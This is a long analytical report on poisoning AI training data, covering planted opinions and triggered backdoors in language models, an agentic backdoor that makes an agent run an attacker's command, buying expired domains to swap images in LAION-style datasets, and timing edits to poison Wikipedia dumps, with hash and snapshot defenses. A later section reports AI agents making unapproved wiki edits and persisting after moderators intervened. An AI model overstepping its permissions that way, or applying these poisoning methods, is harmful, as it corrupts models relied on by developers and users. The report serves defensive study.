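Opinions fit more naturally than gibberish into comments and Wikipedia edits. In the training half of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf's team planted claims that Citroën was better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus, and Pfizer better than Moderna. The poison had no trigger, so it was meant to affect every user who asked about these companies.

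They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted claims made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. They then tested each model on comparisons that were not in the training text, measuring how often it gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows each model's difference from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning (later training on example requests and answers).

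| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.1% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, only 2.6 points of that 19-point shift remained, or about 14%. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift.

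The last 2.6 points could be noise, since the same model had 3.3 points left when it was trained on only a tenth as much poison. The claims in the table were written as conversations between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues used the same kind of claims without conversation labels, which is closer to how people write comments, the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

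Before tuning, every model shifted more when a higher percentage of its training text was poisoned. But the larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage gave them more poison. The pattern looks different when measured in approximate numbers of poisoned tokens.

| Poisoned tokens | Model and rate | Shift before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million parameters, 0.001% | +11.1 |
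| 2.6 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million parameters, 0.01% | +17.6 |

Models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text shifted by similar amounts, even when the poisoning rates differed tenfold. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this, and larger models may learn more from each example. Still, the result suggests that changing a model's opinions, like planting a backdoor, takes a fairly constant amount of poisoned text, at least before instruction tuning. Opinions and backdoors seem to differ mostly in what happens from that stage on.

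### When the corpus contains the truth as well

A planted claim about a well-known fact competes with many correct statements. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied this competition in Qwen2.5, a family of open models that had already learned the right answers. They further trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of false statements.

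| False share of the statements | Answers that became false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or more | over 55% |

These percentages are shares of the text about the chosen facts, so they cannot be compared with a poisoning rate for a whole corpus. An attacker would probably need to produce a sizeable share of a corpus's text on a subject. This is impractical for the capital of France but may be easy for a small company or an obscure medicine. Surprisingly, Churina and colleagues found that common facts shifted more than specialised ones, but they gave every fact the same exposure. In a real corpus, far more correct statements would support the common facts.

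*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (2025) describes a simulated attack on the Pile, a large text collection. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Even that small a share of a huge corpus can be a large part of what it contains about one narrow medical topic, which may help explain the result.

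There is also evidence that dilution reduces memorisation of exact passages. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, models with 8 billion parameters memorised the text less well when trained on the larger corpus. This seems to conflict with the 250-document result. Model size explains some of the difference, because Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise from fewer copies, and Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and data together. It can't explain all of it, because a model of fixed size also needed about the same number of documents to learn the gibberish backdoor when trained on up to four times as much text.

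A more likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so training on ordinary text rarely changes what the model does after the trigger. A planted biography, by contrast, resembles many other biographies, and training on those pushes the model towards different names and dates.

The position of the text in training also matters. Models with 1 billion parameters that were trained on the inserted passages only in the first quarter of training had not retained them by the end, while those trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual. A frontrunner can't control this order, but a developer could put comments and other untrusted text early. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues put poison at the start of a later training stage, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero.

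### Whether later training removes the poison

The experiments disagree most about whether backdoors survive later training. The gibberish backdoor survived in every size of model that Zhang and colleagues tried, but the German backdoor nearly disappeared when Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers. They meant this as a stand-in for safety training, but it targeted the backdoor unusually directly, because the examples taught the model not to answer in German. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose such examples.

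In the most demanding test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that can operate a user's computer, run an attacker's command. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, followed by three stages of clean training. The trigger was either a rare string, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, or ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request.

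| Parameters | Success with ordinary text as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once, which favors the attacker. They argue that this is fair because a real agent would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command and did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

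This behaviour needs much more poisoned text than gibberish does. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish. The main results used about 500,000 documents, 200 times as many. If each edit had a 6.5% chance of getting into a dump, a frontrunner would need 7.7 million edits to place that many documents, which is more than the number of articles in English Wikipedia.

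Larger models kept more of this backdoor through later training, while in the study by Graf and colleagues larger models kept less of a planted opinion. Part of the reason is probably that clean conversations don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the behaviour attached to it, whereas an opinion affects ordinary answers, which later training changes. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences did survive later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used different conversations for that training than Graf and colleagues did and, for models of similar size, more poisoned text. Either could explain the different results.

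So far, there is fairly good evidence that a few hundred poisoned documents can have a lasting effect when the effect is gibberish set off by a trigger, but only weak evidence that they can lastingly change a model's opinions. The two opposite trends with model size come from models of at most 4 billion parameters. Companies' own models are much larger and go through far more later training than any of these experiments included.

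## LAION and other lists of image links: checking downloads with hashes

The training experiments on language models all started with poison already in the corpus. Carlini and colleagues also measured what it would cost an attacker to get poison into image datasets that consist of links.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can swap its pictures but not their captions, because the captions are part of the published list.

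### What expired domains cost

Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a company that sells domain names was also offering it. These are six of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 | Downloads per month |
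|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 107,000 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 59,000 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

The figures in the last two columns are minimums. A few cheap domains hosted many images, so at August 2022 prices an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Larger shares cost much more per image. Spending $10,000, about 170 times as much, would have given an attacker control of roughly six times as many LAION-400M images.

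Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones had some too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.15% of its images for under $10,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, so some domains had expired before they released it.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To find out how many people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for six months. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for the dataset's images.

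They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (The monthly rates for all ten datasets add up to about 115, which would give closer to 700 over six months.) The true number was probably higher, because the rule misses anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses. It also misses people who download only part of a list, as most users of LAION's largest lists do.

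### A thousand replaced pictures

Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M to find out whether so few images could matter. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, so they can classify an image by finding the category name that fits it best.

The researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple", and an unrelated picture for each. For every label, they found 1,000 entries that had the word in their captions and whose domains were for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with the unrelated picture and kept the captions. After training on this copy, the model gave 60% of the unrelated pictures the label that the researchers had chosen for them. The domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000.

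One thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives a figure ten times smaller. In a similar test, the researchers paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then flagged about 90% of them as unsuitable.

These success rates are rough, since 60% of ten pictures is only six. To save money, the researchers ran all twenty attacks in a single training run, so the corpus held about 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005% of the total. The model went through the whole dataset 32 times, so it was exposed to each replaced image 32 times rather than once. The effect was also narrow, because each attack targeted one picture chosen in advance. Even so, the test showed that an attacker who can't write the captions can succeed by picking domains whose captions already contain the right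 words.

### Looking for past attacks

For years before the study, anyone could have bought expired domains that appeared in these lists. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different pictures.

The original files were available for Conceptual Captions 3M. In a comparison of images by appearance, only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact hashes found two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had temporarily let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their images.

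The original LAION-400M files no longer existed, so the researchers compared CLIP's numerical summaries of them with summaries of the current images. By August 2022, 183 million images, or 45% of the dataset, differed at least slightly from the originals. These images came from 4.2 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence against a large attack, but they checked only about one domain in a thousand, so they could have missed a small attack.

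### Comparing the hashes

For the hash check that stops this attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit number. The maintainer publishes the hash, h, and the user's software keeps a picture only if

H(x′) = h, where h = H(x)

Here x is the picture the maintainer hashed, x′ is the picture the user received, and H is the hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who buys the domain can therefore remove the picture from the dataset but can't replace it.

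This protection is expensive because websites are always resizing pictures, compressing them again or adding watermarks. The researchers measured the loss for three datasets:

| Dataset | Original images | Still online | Still matching the hash | Share of the original left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 2.9 million | 1.1 million | 33% |
| FaceScrub | 106,863 | 51,847 | about 36,600 | 34% |
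| PubFig | 58,795 | 20,668 | about 9,800 | 17% |

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.8 million pictures in Conceptual Captions changed but stayed online, and another 400,000 disappeared. A user who checked hashes in 2023 would have had to discard the changed pictures, which made up more than half the dataset. Someone who downloads a list soon after its release should lose much less.

Some of the rejected pictures were useless anyway. PubFig and FaceScrub contain photographs of celebrities, so the researchers tested whether software could still recognise the person in a changed picture. It correctly identified the person in 88.2% of the changed FaceScrub pictures, but in only 46.8% of those from PubFig. Some websites had replaced the photograph with a placeholder. Others had resized it, so the coordinates in the list no longer pointed to the face.

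### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, for example which areas are lighter than average, so a resized copy gets the same hash or nearly the same one. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. Checking downloads with them would keep many of the harmless pictures that a SHA-256 check rejects.

A perceptual hash summarizes a picture and leaves out detail, so many different pictures can have the same hash. An attacker can adjust a harmful picture until its hash matches that of the original. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack, although they can still catch accidental changes, such as a picture being replaced by a placeholder.

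The search for past attacks suggests another compromise, which is to reject a changed picture only if its domain has also changed hands. This would keep most resized and re-encoded pictures, but it would not protect against a hacked website or an owner who turns malicious. Users would also need reliable ownership records for millions of domains.

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

PubFig and FaceScrub already had cryptographic hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them, but only two of the twelve most popular download scripts for these datasets checked the hashes, and one of those required the user to run a separate program. A version of LAION-5B also came with hashes, but they covered the text of the address and caption, which stay the same when someone swaps the picture.

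The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now include hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, a free program that had made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

According to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI (a public library of Python software), the program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default, but compares it with a published hash only if the user turns that option on. The page suggests the option for users who "want to be extra safe". Nobody has published figures on how many users turn it on.

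The protection that the conference reviewers called standard is therefore still optional, and many downloads of a list with published hashes may be unprotected.

Carlini and colleagues report that LAION publishes SHA-256 hashes, but LAION (2024), in its announcement of a revised LAION-5B, describes comparing MD5 hashes, an older and weaker type. Researchers can easily make two new files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker who supplied the original picture could also prepare a poisoned one that matches it. No one has shown a practical way to match the MD5 hash of a file that already exists. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers, therefore probably overstates the risk for other people's pictures when it warns that an attacker may find it easy to pad a poisoned file until it has the original's MD5 hash.

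LAION also used its hashes to find links to illegal images. 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* that LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found such links in LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations then gave LAION lists of hashes of known illegal images. LAION compared these with its own hashes and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them.

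The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, is still a list of about 5.5 billion links. LAION writes that comparing hashes prevents unknown images from entering a dataset rebuilt from the list, but this is true only for users who turn the comparison on. People still use these lists. In mid-2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of the safer version showed 4,269 downloads in a month, though these were downloads of the list, not the images.

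*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images, and followed the recommendation to publish a SHA-256 hash for each. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that every user still has to scrape the web to get the images. Researchers also still use CommonPool's links in new work. For example, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) released new captions for about 325 million DataComp images.

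*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids split-view poisoning by storing the images itself, which its makers can do because they understand the pictures to be in the public domain. They replace any image they have to remove with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. Storing the images also spares museums and other public institutions the cost of serving them to every new user. Most pictures on the web are under copyright, however, so few large datasets could do the same.

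### When the change comes before the hash

A matching hash proves that the user has the same picture the maintainer hashed, but not that the maintainer hashed the right one. Suppose an address has always returned a photograph of a bridge. The maintainer hashes whatever the address returns on 1 June, and a user downloads from it on 1 July.

| When the attacker swaps the picture | What the maintainer hashes | What the user receives | Result of the check |
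|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, after hashing | The bridge | The attacker's picture | No match: the software discards it |
| 31 May, before hashing | The attacker's picture | The attacker's picture | Match: the software keeps it |

The software works correctly in both cases, but it stops only the attacker who acted after the hash was made. If the attacker swapped the picture on 31 May and the real owner restored the picture of the bridge in mid-June, the check would reject the restored picture because the hash came from the attacker's version.

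A frontrunning attacker always changes the content before it is hashed. Hashing sooner would not help, because even a hash made at the instant of capture would match the altered text. *Trainwreck* states that defenders need a copy they know to be clean before hashes are useful.

If the maintainer of a list of links computes the hashes late, they may match pictures that have already been replaced. LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022 but says it computed the hashes in March 2023, in response to the study by Carlini's team. LAION also says in *Questions, answered* that it discarded the pictures after processing them. Unless it used a copy that someone had kept from the original collection, the hashes describe whatever the addresses returned months later. In that case, someone who bought an expired domain in the autumn of 2022 could have replaced a picture, and LAION would have hashed the replacement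 as if it were the original. LAION could look for such replacements by comparing the later pictures with CLIP summaries from the original collection, as Carlini's team did for LAION-400M.

The gap can be much longer for CommonPool. Its makers took links and captions from Common Crawl archives dating from 2014 to 2022 and only then tried to download the images. They tried about 40 billion links and obtained 16.8 billion images. Some captions could therefore be eight years older than their images, long enough for a domain to change owners. Gadre and colleagues accurately describe the hashes as a guard against poisoning in later downloads.

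### What hashes still do for snapshots

A published hash lets all users of a snapshot check that they have the same file. Without one, a dishonest curator or a compromised download server could send a poisoned version to one company and a clean version to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording hashes in a public log, so that a curator couldn't secretly give different users different hashes.

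Hashes also reveal later tampering with a stored dump, just as they do for a fixed file like CIFAR-10.

After someone discovers poison in a dump, developers can use the dump's hash to identify stored copies without reading them. If a developer deletes the false sentence from a copy, that copy will fail the hash check. The poisoned original will still pass until the curator publishes a corrected dump with a new hash.

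## The proposal to shuffle or delay Wikipedia's snapshots

A hash cannot expose an edit made before Wikimedia copied the article, so a defence against frontrunning has to change how Wikimedia makes its snapshots. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia could copy the articles in a random order, so that outsiders can't tell when it will reach a particular one. Alternatively, it could hold each copy for a day or so before publishing it, and remove any edits that trusted moderators revert in that time.

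If Wikipedia shuffles or delays its snapshots, a malicious edit has to last longer to do harm. An attacker who can time an edit to within an hour of the copy needs it to survive only about an hour. If the edit has to survive longer than the moderation delay, Δ, someone will usually revert it in time.

### Copying the articles in a random order

In 2022, capture times were predictable because the workers copied articles in order of ID, at nearly the same pace for each dump. If Wikimedia shuffled the articles for every dump, an attacker could not use an article's last capture time to predict its next one. The attacker would know only that a worker would copy the article at some point during the dump.

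Suppose a dump takes 24 hours and every bad edit lasts exactly 2.5 hours, the average delay that Carlini and colleagues give. Someone who edits an article at noon, while the dump is running, succeeds only if a worker copies it before 14:30. The chance of that is 2.5/24, or about 10%. With L for the length of the dump,

protected share = 1 − Δ/L = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

The random order would also have to stay secret until the dump was finished. Wikimedia publishes live statistics on dumps in progress, and if these showed which articles the workers had not yet reached, an attacker could wait until the last hour and edit only those.

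Shuffling protects short dumps much less. English Wikipedia's dump took nearly a day in 2022, so changing the order alone would have been enough, but smaller editions finish far sooner. *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, a page on Wikimedia's software tracker, Phabricator, lists how long a newer export system took for each large edition. French took a little over three hours and Swedish 58 minutes. If bad edits last 2.5 hours there too, shuffling would protect about 20% of French articles and no Swedish ones, because an edit made at the start of the Swedish export would outlast it. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest making the export take longer as well as shuffling the articles.

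### Why the remaining 10% is not worse than 6.5%

Carlini and colleagues estimated that timed edits could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if there were no defence, and shuffling would leave 10% unprotected. At first sight, then, shuffling seems to help the attacker.

The two figures come from different assumptions. The 6.5% figure is based on the worst timing for the attacker and the full range of measured revert times. The 10% figure has no such safety margin and is based on every bad edit lasting exactly 2.5 hours.

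A fair comparison uses the same assumptions with and without shuffling. If every bad edit lasted 2.5 hours, an attacker who could predict to within an hour when a page would be copied would succeed nearly 100% of the time. Shuffling would cut that rate to 10%.

Shuffling looks less effective when its benefit is calculated from the measured revert times. About 32% of reverts took more than an hour, so an edit made an hour before the copy had roughly a 32% chance of being included. Under shuffling, the attacker's best plan is to edit when the dump starts. The chance of success is the share of bad edits still in place, averaged over the next 24 hours. Based on Carlini and colleagues' figures for five minutes, 30 minutes, an hour and a day, this average is between 11% and 33%. If the share falls smoothly between those points, the average is about 17%.

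| Assumed life of a bad edit | Timed edit, predictable order | Edit at the start, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2.5 hours | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| As measured in 2021 and 2022 | About 32% | About 17% (11% to 33%) |

Under the more realistic assumption, shuffling roughly halves the attacker's chances. It can't reduce them much further, because about 10% of the reverts took more than a day, and an edit that lasts all day gets into a day-long dump whatever order the articles are copied in.

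### Holding the copy for a day

A delay can work even if everyone knows the capture times. A worker copies an article at time t, as before, but Wikimedia waits until t + T to publish the copy, where T is longer than Δ. In the meantime, people can still edit the live article, and the curator applies trusted moderators' reverts to the stored copy.

Carlini and colleagues compare a window of five minutes with a window of one day. Editors made about 50% of reverts within five minutes of the bad edit and about 90% within a day. Lengthening the window therefore reduces the share of bad edits that remain from 50% to 10%:

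0.50 / 0.10 = 5

The fivefold improvement assumes an attacker who can edit within five minutes of the copy, but the forecasts for 2022 were not that precise. An attacker who has to edit an hour ahead has a 32% chance of success without the delay. A one-day hold cuts that to roughly a third, which is still a larger reduction than shuffling gives. Carlini and colleagues also consider the delay the more comprehensive defence.

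The measurements leave out bad edits that nobody ever reverted, so the true share that would survive a day is higher than 10%, though how much higher is unknown.

### Why only trusted editors' changes count

Suppose a worker copies an article at 14:05 on 1 June and Wikimedia holds the copy until 14:05 on 2 June. If Wikimedia applies only trusted editors' changes in that time, an attacker can't alter the copy after 14:05 on 1 June. If it applied every edit, the copy would match the article as it stood on 2 June, and the delay wouldn't stop attackers who made their edit at 14:00 that day. They could also use the extra day to delete accurate passages or undo a moderator's revert.

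The curator also has to take only the trusted editor's change and leave the rest of that editor's version. If an attacker adds a sentence during the hold, and a trusted editor misses it while correcting a comma in another paragraph, the trusted editor's version will include the attacker's sentence. Carlini and colleagues say the curator should "cherrypick" changes, a programmers' term for copying one change without the others around it. This is easy if a moderator has just undone one edit, but harder if several people have since rewritten the same paragraph.

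The proposal doesn't specify who should count as trusted. A short list is harder for attackers to get onto, but it also excludes more helpful reverts. The 90% figure counts reverts by anyone. If trusted editors made only three quarters of the reverts that came between five minutes and a day after an edit, the hold would remove 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points rather than 40, leaving 20% of the bad edits. The improvement would be 2.5-fold instead of fivefold.

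### Repeated edits, quiet articles and changes nobody notices

Carlini and colleagues warn that shuffling protects less well if an attacker uses many accounts to restore the text automatically after each revert. If each edit lasted 2.5 hours, ten edits would keep the text live for a whole day. But half of the reverts came within five minutes, so an attacker would often need many more edits, and editors could lock the article. A hold works better against repeated edits, because text that an attacker restores after the copy never enters the dump, and a single trusted revert is enough to remove what the worker copied.

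Neither defence works well on articles that few people watch. If a bad edit to an obscure article typically lasts a week, it will usually outlast both a shuffled day-long dump and a one-day hold. Ordinary vandals presumably want readers, so many of the measured reverts were probably on articles that people read. An attacker who only wants to reach the dump can choose articles that few people read, so the averages overstate the protection against that attacker.

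Nor would either defence stop subtle changes that no moderator would revert, especially if an attacker introduced them gradually.

A delay would also make the data older, but this is a smaller problem. The newest monthly dump is already about two weeks old on average, and one more day makes little difference to a developer who will train on it for months. Even a week's delay might be acceptable, and it would allow time for some of the slower reverts.

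It may matter more that dumps are accurate records, because people also use them as backups and to run maintenance programs. If Wikimedia applied only selected reverts to a copy, an article in it might not match any version that ever existed. Wikimedia could avoid this problem by publishing the corrected copy beside the unaltered one. Developers could also do much of the work themselves, because the full-history files contain every version of each article. For example, a developer could train on the June text and use the July file to find edits that someone reverted soon after the June copy.

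### What AI agents could change

All these estimates depend on how quickly people reverted bad edits in 2021 and 2022. AI agents can now edit wikis too, and on 5 October 2026 Wikimedia reported unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that none of the agents' edits were on pages visible to general readers, and that almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people can practise editing. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool. Wikimedia believes these edits were potentially malicious and were meant to let the agents fetch data from other websites through the tool. Wikipedia allows bots that their operators disclose and the community approves, but nobody had sought approval for these agents. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, and it did not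 suggest that they were trying to get text into a dump.

Wikimedia is more worried about what agents might do next. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's warning that agents might "make misleading edits at scale", which volunteers and security staff would have to find and undo. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, on "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Editors need this kind of attribution to defend against repeated edits from many accounts, because they have to work out which accounts belong together.

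Agents have also edited pages outside the sandboxes. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that added text to real articles until editors caught and banned it. Agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki unconnected to Wikimedia, and Fortune (2026) reports that they tried to continue after moderators began deleting their pages.

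Automation weakens shuffling by making repeated edits easier, and a large increase in edits could leave volunteers less time for each one. If the average delay before a revert doubled to five hours, the simple formula would give a protected share of 1 − 5/24, or 79%, instead of 90%. Wikimedia could respond to slower moderation by holding its dumps for longer, which is much easier than stretching the copying over several days. But a longer hold will not help with bad edits that editors never revert, and there may be more of these because agents can write fluent, plausible text. Automated reviewers could also shorten revert times, and nobody seems to have measured whether agents have changed them on Wikipedia.

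### How Wikimedia makes its dumps now

Wikimedia currently runs two monthly snapshot systems. On its download page, as a Wikimedia mirror showed it in August 2026, it recommends the newer one, MediaWiki Content File Exports, and marks the older XML dumps as deprecated. (XML is a standard format for structured text.)

However, the older system still makes pages-articles, the file that matters most for training. This file contains the articles along with templates, descriptions of media files and some other pages. A Wikimedia engineer told users that the change affects only two other sets of files, one with the current version of every page and one with every page's full history. The engineer wrote that there was no plan to remove pages-articles from the older system, although Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists turning off that system's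 XML export as a goal of the project.

The older system probably still copies articles in order of ID. *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025) reported a fault in the English dump of September 2025, and the engineers' logs show that its article files still covered consecutive ranges of IDs, starting with 1 to 41,242 and 41,243 to 151,573. This isn't conclusive, because software could copy articles in one order and store them in another. Wikimedia also moved the older dumps to a new scheduler in July 2025, so the timings from 2022 may no longer apply even if the order does.

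The newer exports read articles from a separate table that holds every version of every page, instead of reading them one by one from the live database. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes the 2024 design, in which a stream of edits fills the table with a lag of about an hour. Software then compares the table with a copy of Wikimedia's database, daily for recent edits and monthly for the whole history, and fetches any versions that are missing or don't match. This catches copying errors but not vandalism, because a false sentence passes the check if the table recorded it accurately.

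The exports start on the 1st of the month, and in the run that the engineers describe, exporting the full history of English Wikipedia took a little over 26 hours. The engineers don't state in their notes when an export fixes the text of each article. If it captures every article as it stood at a single moment, shuffling would be useless, because an attacker would need to predict only that moment. A hold would still work just as well.

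There is no public sign that Wikimedia has adopted either defence. Neither shuffling nor waiting for reverts appears in the 2026 decision on monthly dumps or in the engineers' notes on how the new exports run. That doesn't prove that Wikimedia rejected the proposals or has no unpublished safeguards.

Ending the mid-month dumps cut an attacker's chances at poisoning English Wikipedia from 24 a year to 12, but a poisoned dump now stays the newest one for a whole month.

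An experimental Wikimedia service that publishes only recent additions and changes comes closest to a hold. Each run records the highest edit number from 12 hours before it starts, which suggests that the service leaves out the newest edits. The service's description gives no reason for the gap and doesn't mention applying reverts. Without that step, the gap would only move the attacker's deadline 12 hours earlier.

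### Reviewed versions, automatic reverts and risk scores

Wikipedia's existing review system could provide some of the same protection. On several editions, including the German one, experienced users mark versions of an article as reviewed, and most readers see the latest reviewed version by default. A curator who copied that version would keep out unapproved last-minute edits without having to wait. However, the ordinary dumps contain the newest version, reviewed or not, and English Wikipedia requires this kind of review on only a small share of its articles. Reviewers also look mainly for obvious vandalism, so a plausible false date could still pass.

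Automatic reverting shortens the moderation delay itself. ClueBot NG, a program that has run on English Wikipedia since 2010, scores new edits and undoes those that are very likely to be vandalism, often within seconds. It is one reason so many bad edits disappear within five minutes, so the estimates from 2022 already include much of its benefit. Wikimedia could add such programs to the list of trusted editors whose reverts it applies during a hold. These programs are designed to leave doubtful cases to people, because undoing too many good edits would drive volunteers away.

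Developers can also get information about risk along with the text. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, supplies articles in bulk to search engines, AI companies and other users, and offers some access through free accounts. Its *API Data Dictionary* labels some data fields "Credibility Signal", meaning that they help customers decide how to handle a particular version of an article. One signal estimates how likely editors are to revert that version.

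A developer could use an earlier version of any article whose newest version scored as risky, instead of waiting a day to see whether someone reverted it. The developer would have to choose a threshold, and a strict one would discard many good edits, especially by newcomers. Because the score predicts what human editors would revert, an edit that a moderator would read and leave alone will probably also get a low risk score.

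## The 2025 security-agency guidance: recording where data came from

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) made shuffling and delaying snapshots official advice. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, released it on 22 May 2025 with CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is not legally binding, but CISA's announcement of the same day, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, encourages military contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it.

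The agencies cite the study by Carlini and colleagues and treat both frontrunning and split-view poisoning as "viable threats" to anyone who uses web-scale data. Their advice depends on how the dataset is made.

| Type of dataset | Advice to curators | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of links, such as LAION's | Publish a hash of every file, download the files again from time to time, and remove or flag any that have changed | Check the hashes and discard files that don't match |
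| Snapshots, such as Wikipedia's | Copy pages in a random order, or allow time for review before release | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
| Web crawls | None specific to crawls | Trust content only if many websites carry it, and avoid crawls if you can't afford to check them |

The agencies' description of frontrunning is accurate, apart from some details. They write that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", which makes a deliberately cautious estimate sound like a maximum. They also mention twice-monthly dumps, which was correct in 2025 but is now out of date. They recommend "freezing edits" until reviewers have looked at them, while Carlini and colleagues proposed holding back only the copy. Locking the live articles would also prevent volunteers from reverting edits.

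Some of the advice is hard to follow. The agencies don't name a trusted party that verifies Wikipedia's dumps. Few language model developers could avoid web crawls, since most start from Common Crawl. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no "known compromised data", but a curator could honestly certify a dump containing a false sentence that nobody had noticed.

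When there are few poisoned examples, the agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber them. But five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did not weaken a backdoor that made models output gibberish.

### Law-firm summaries and later guidance

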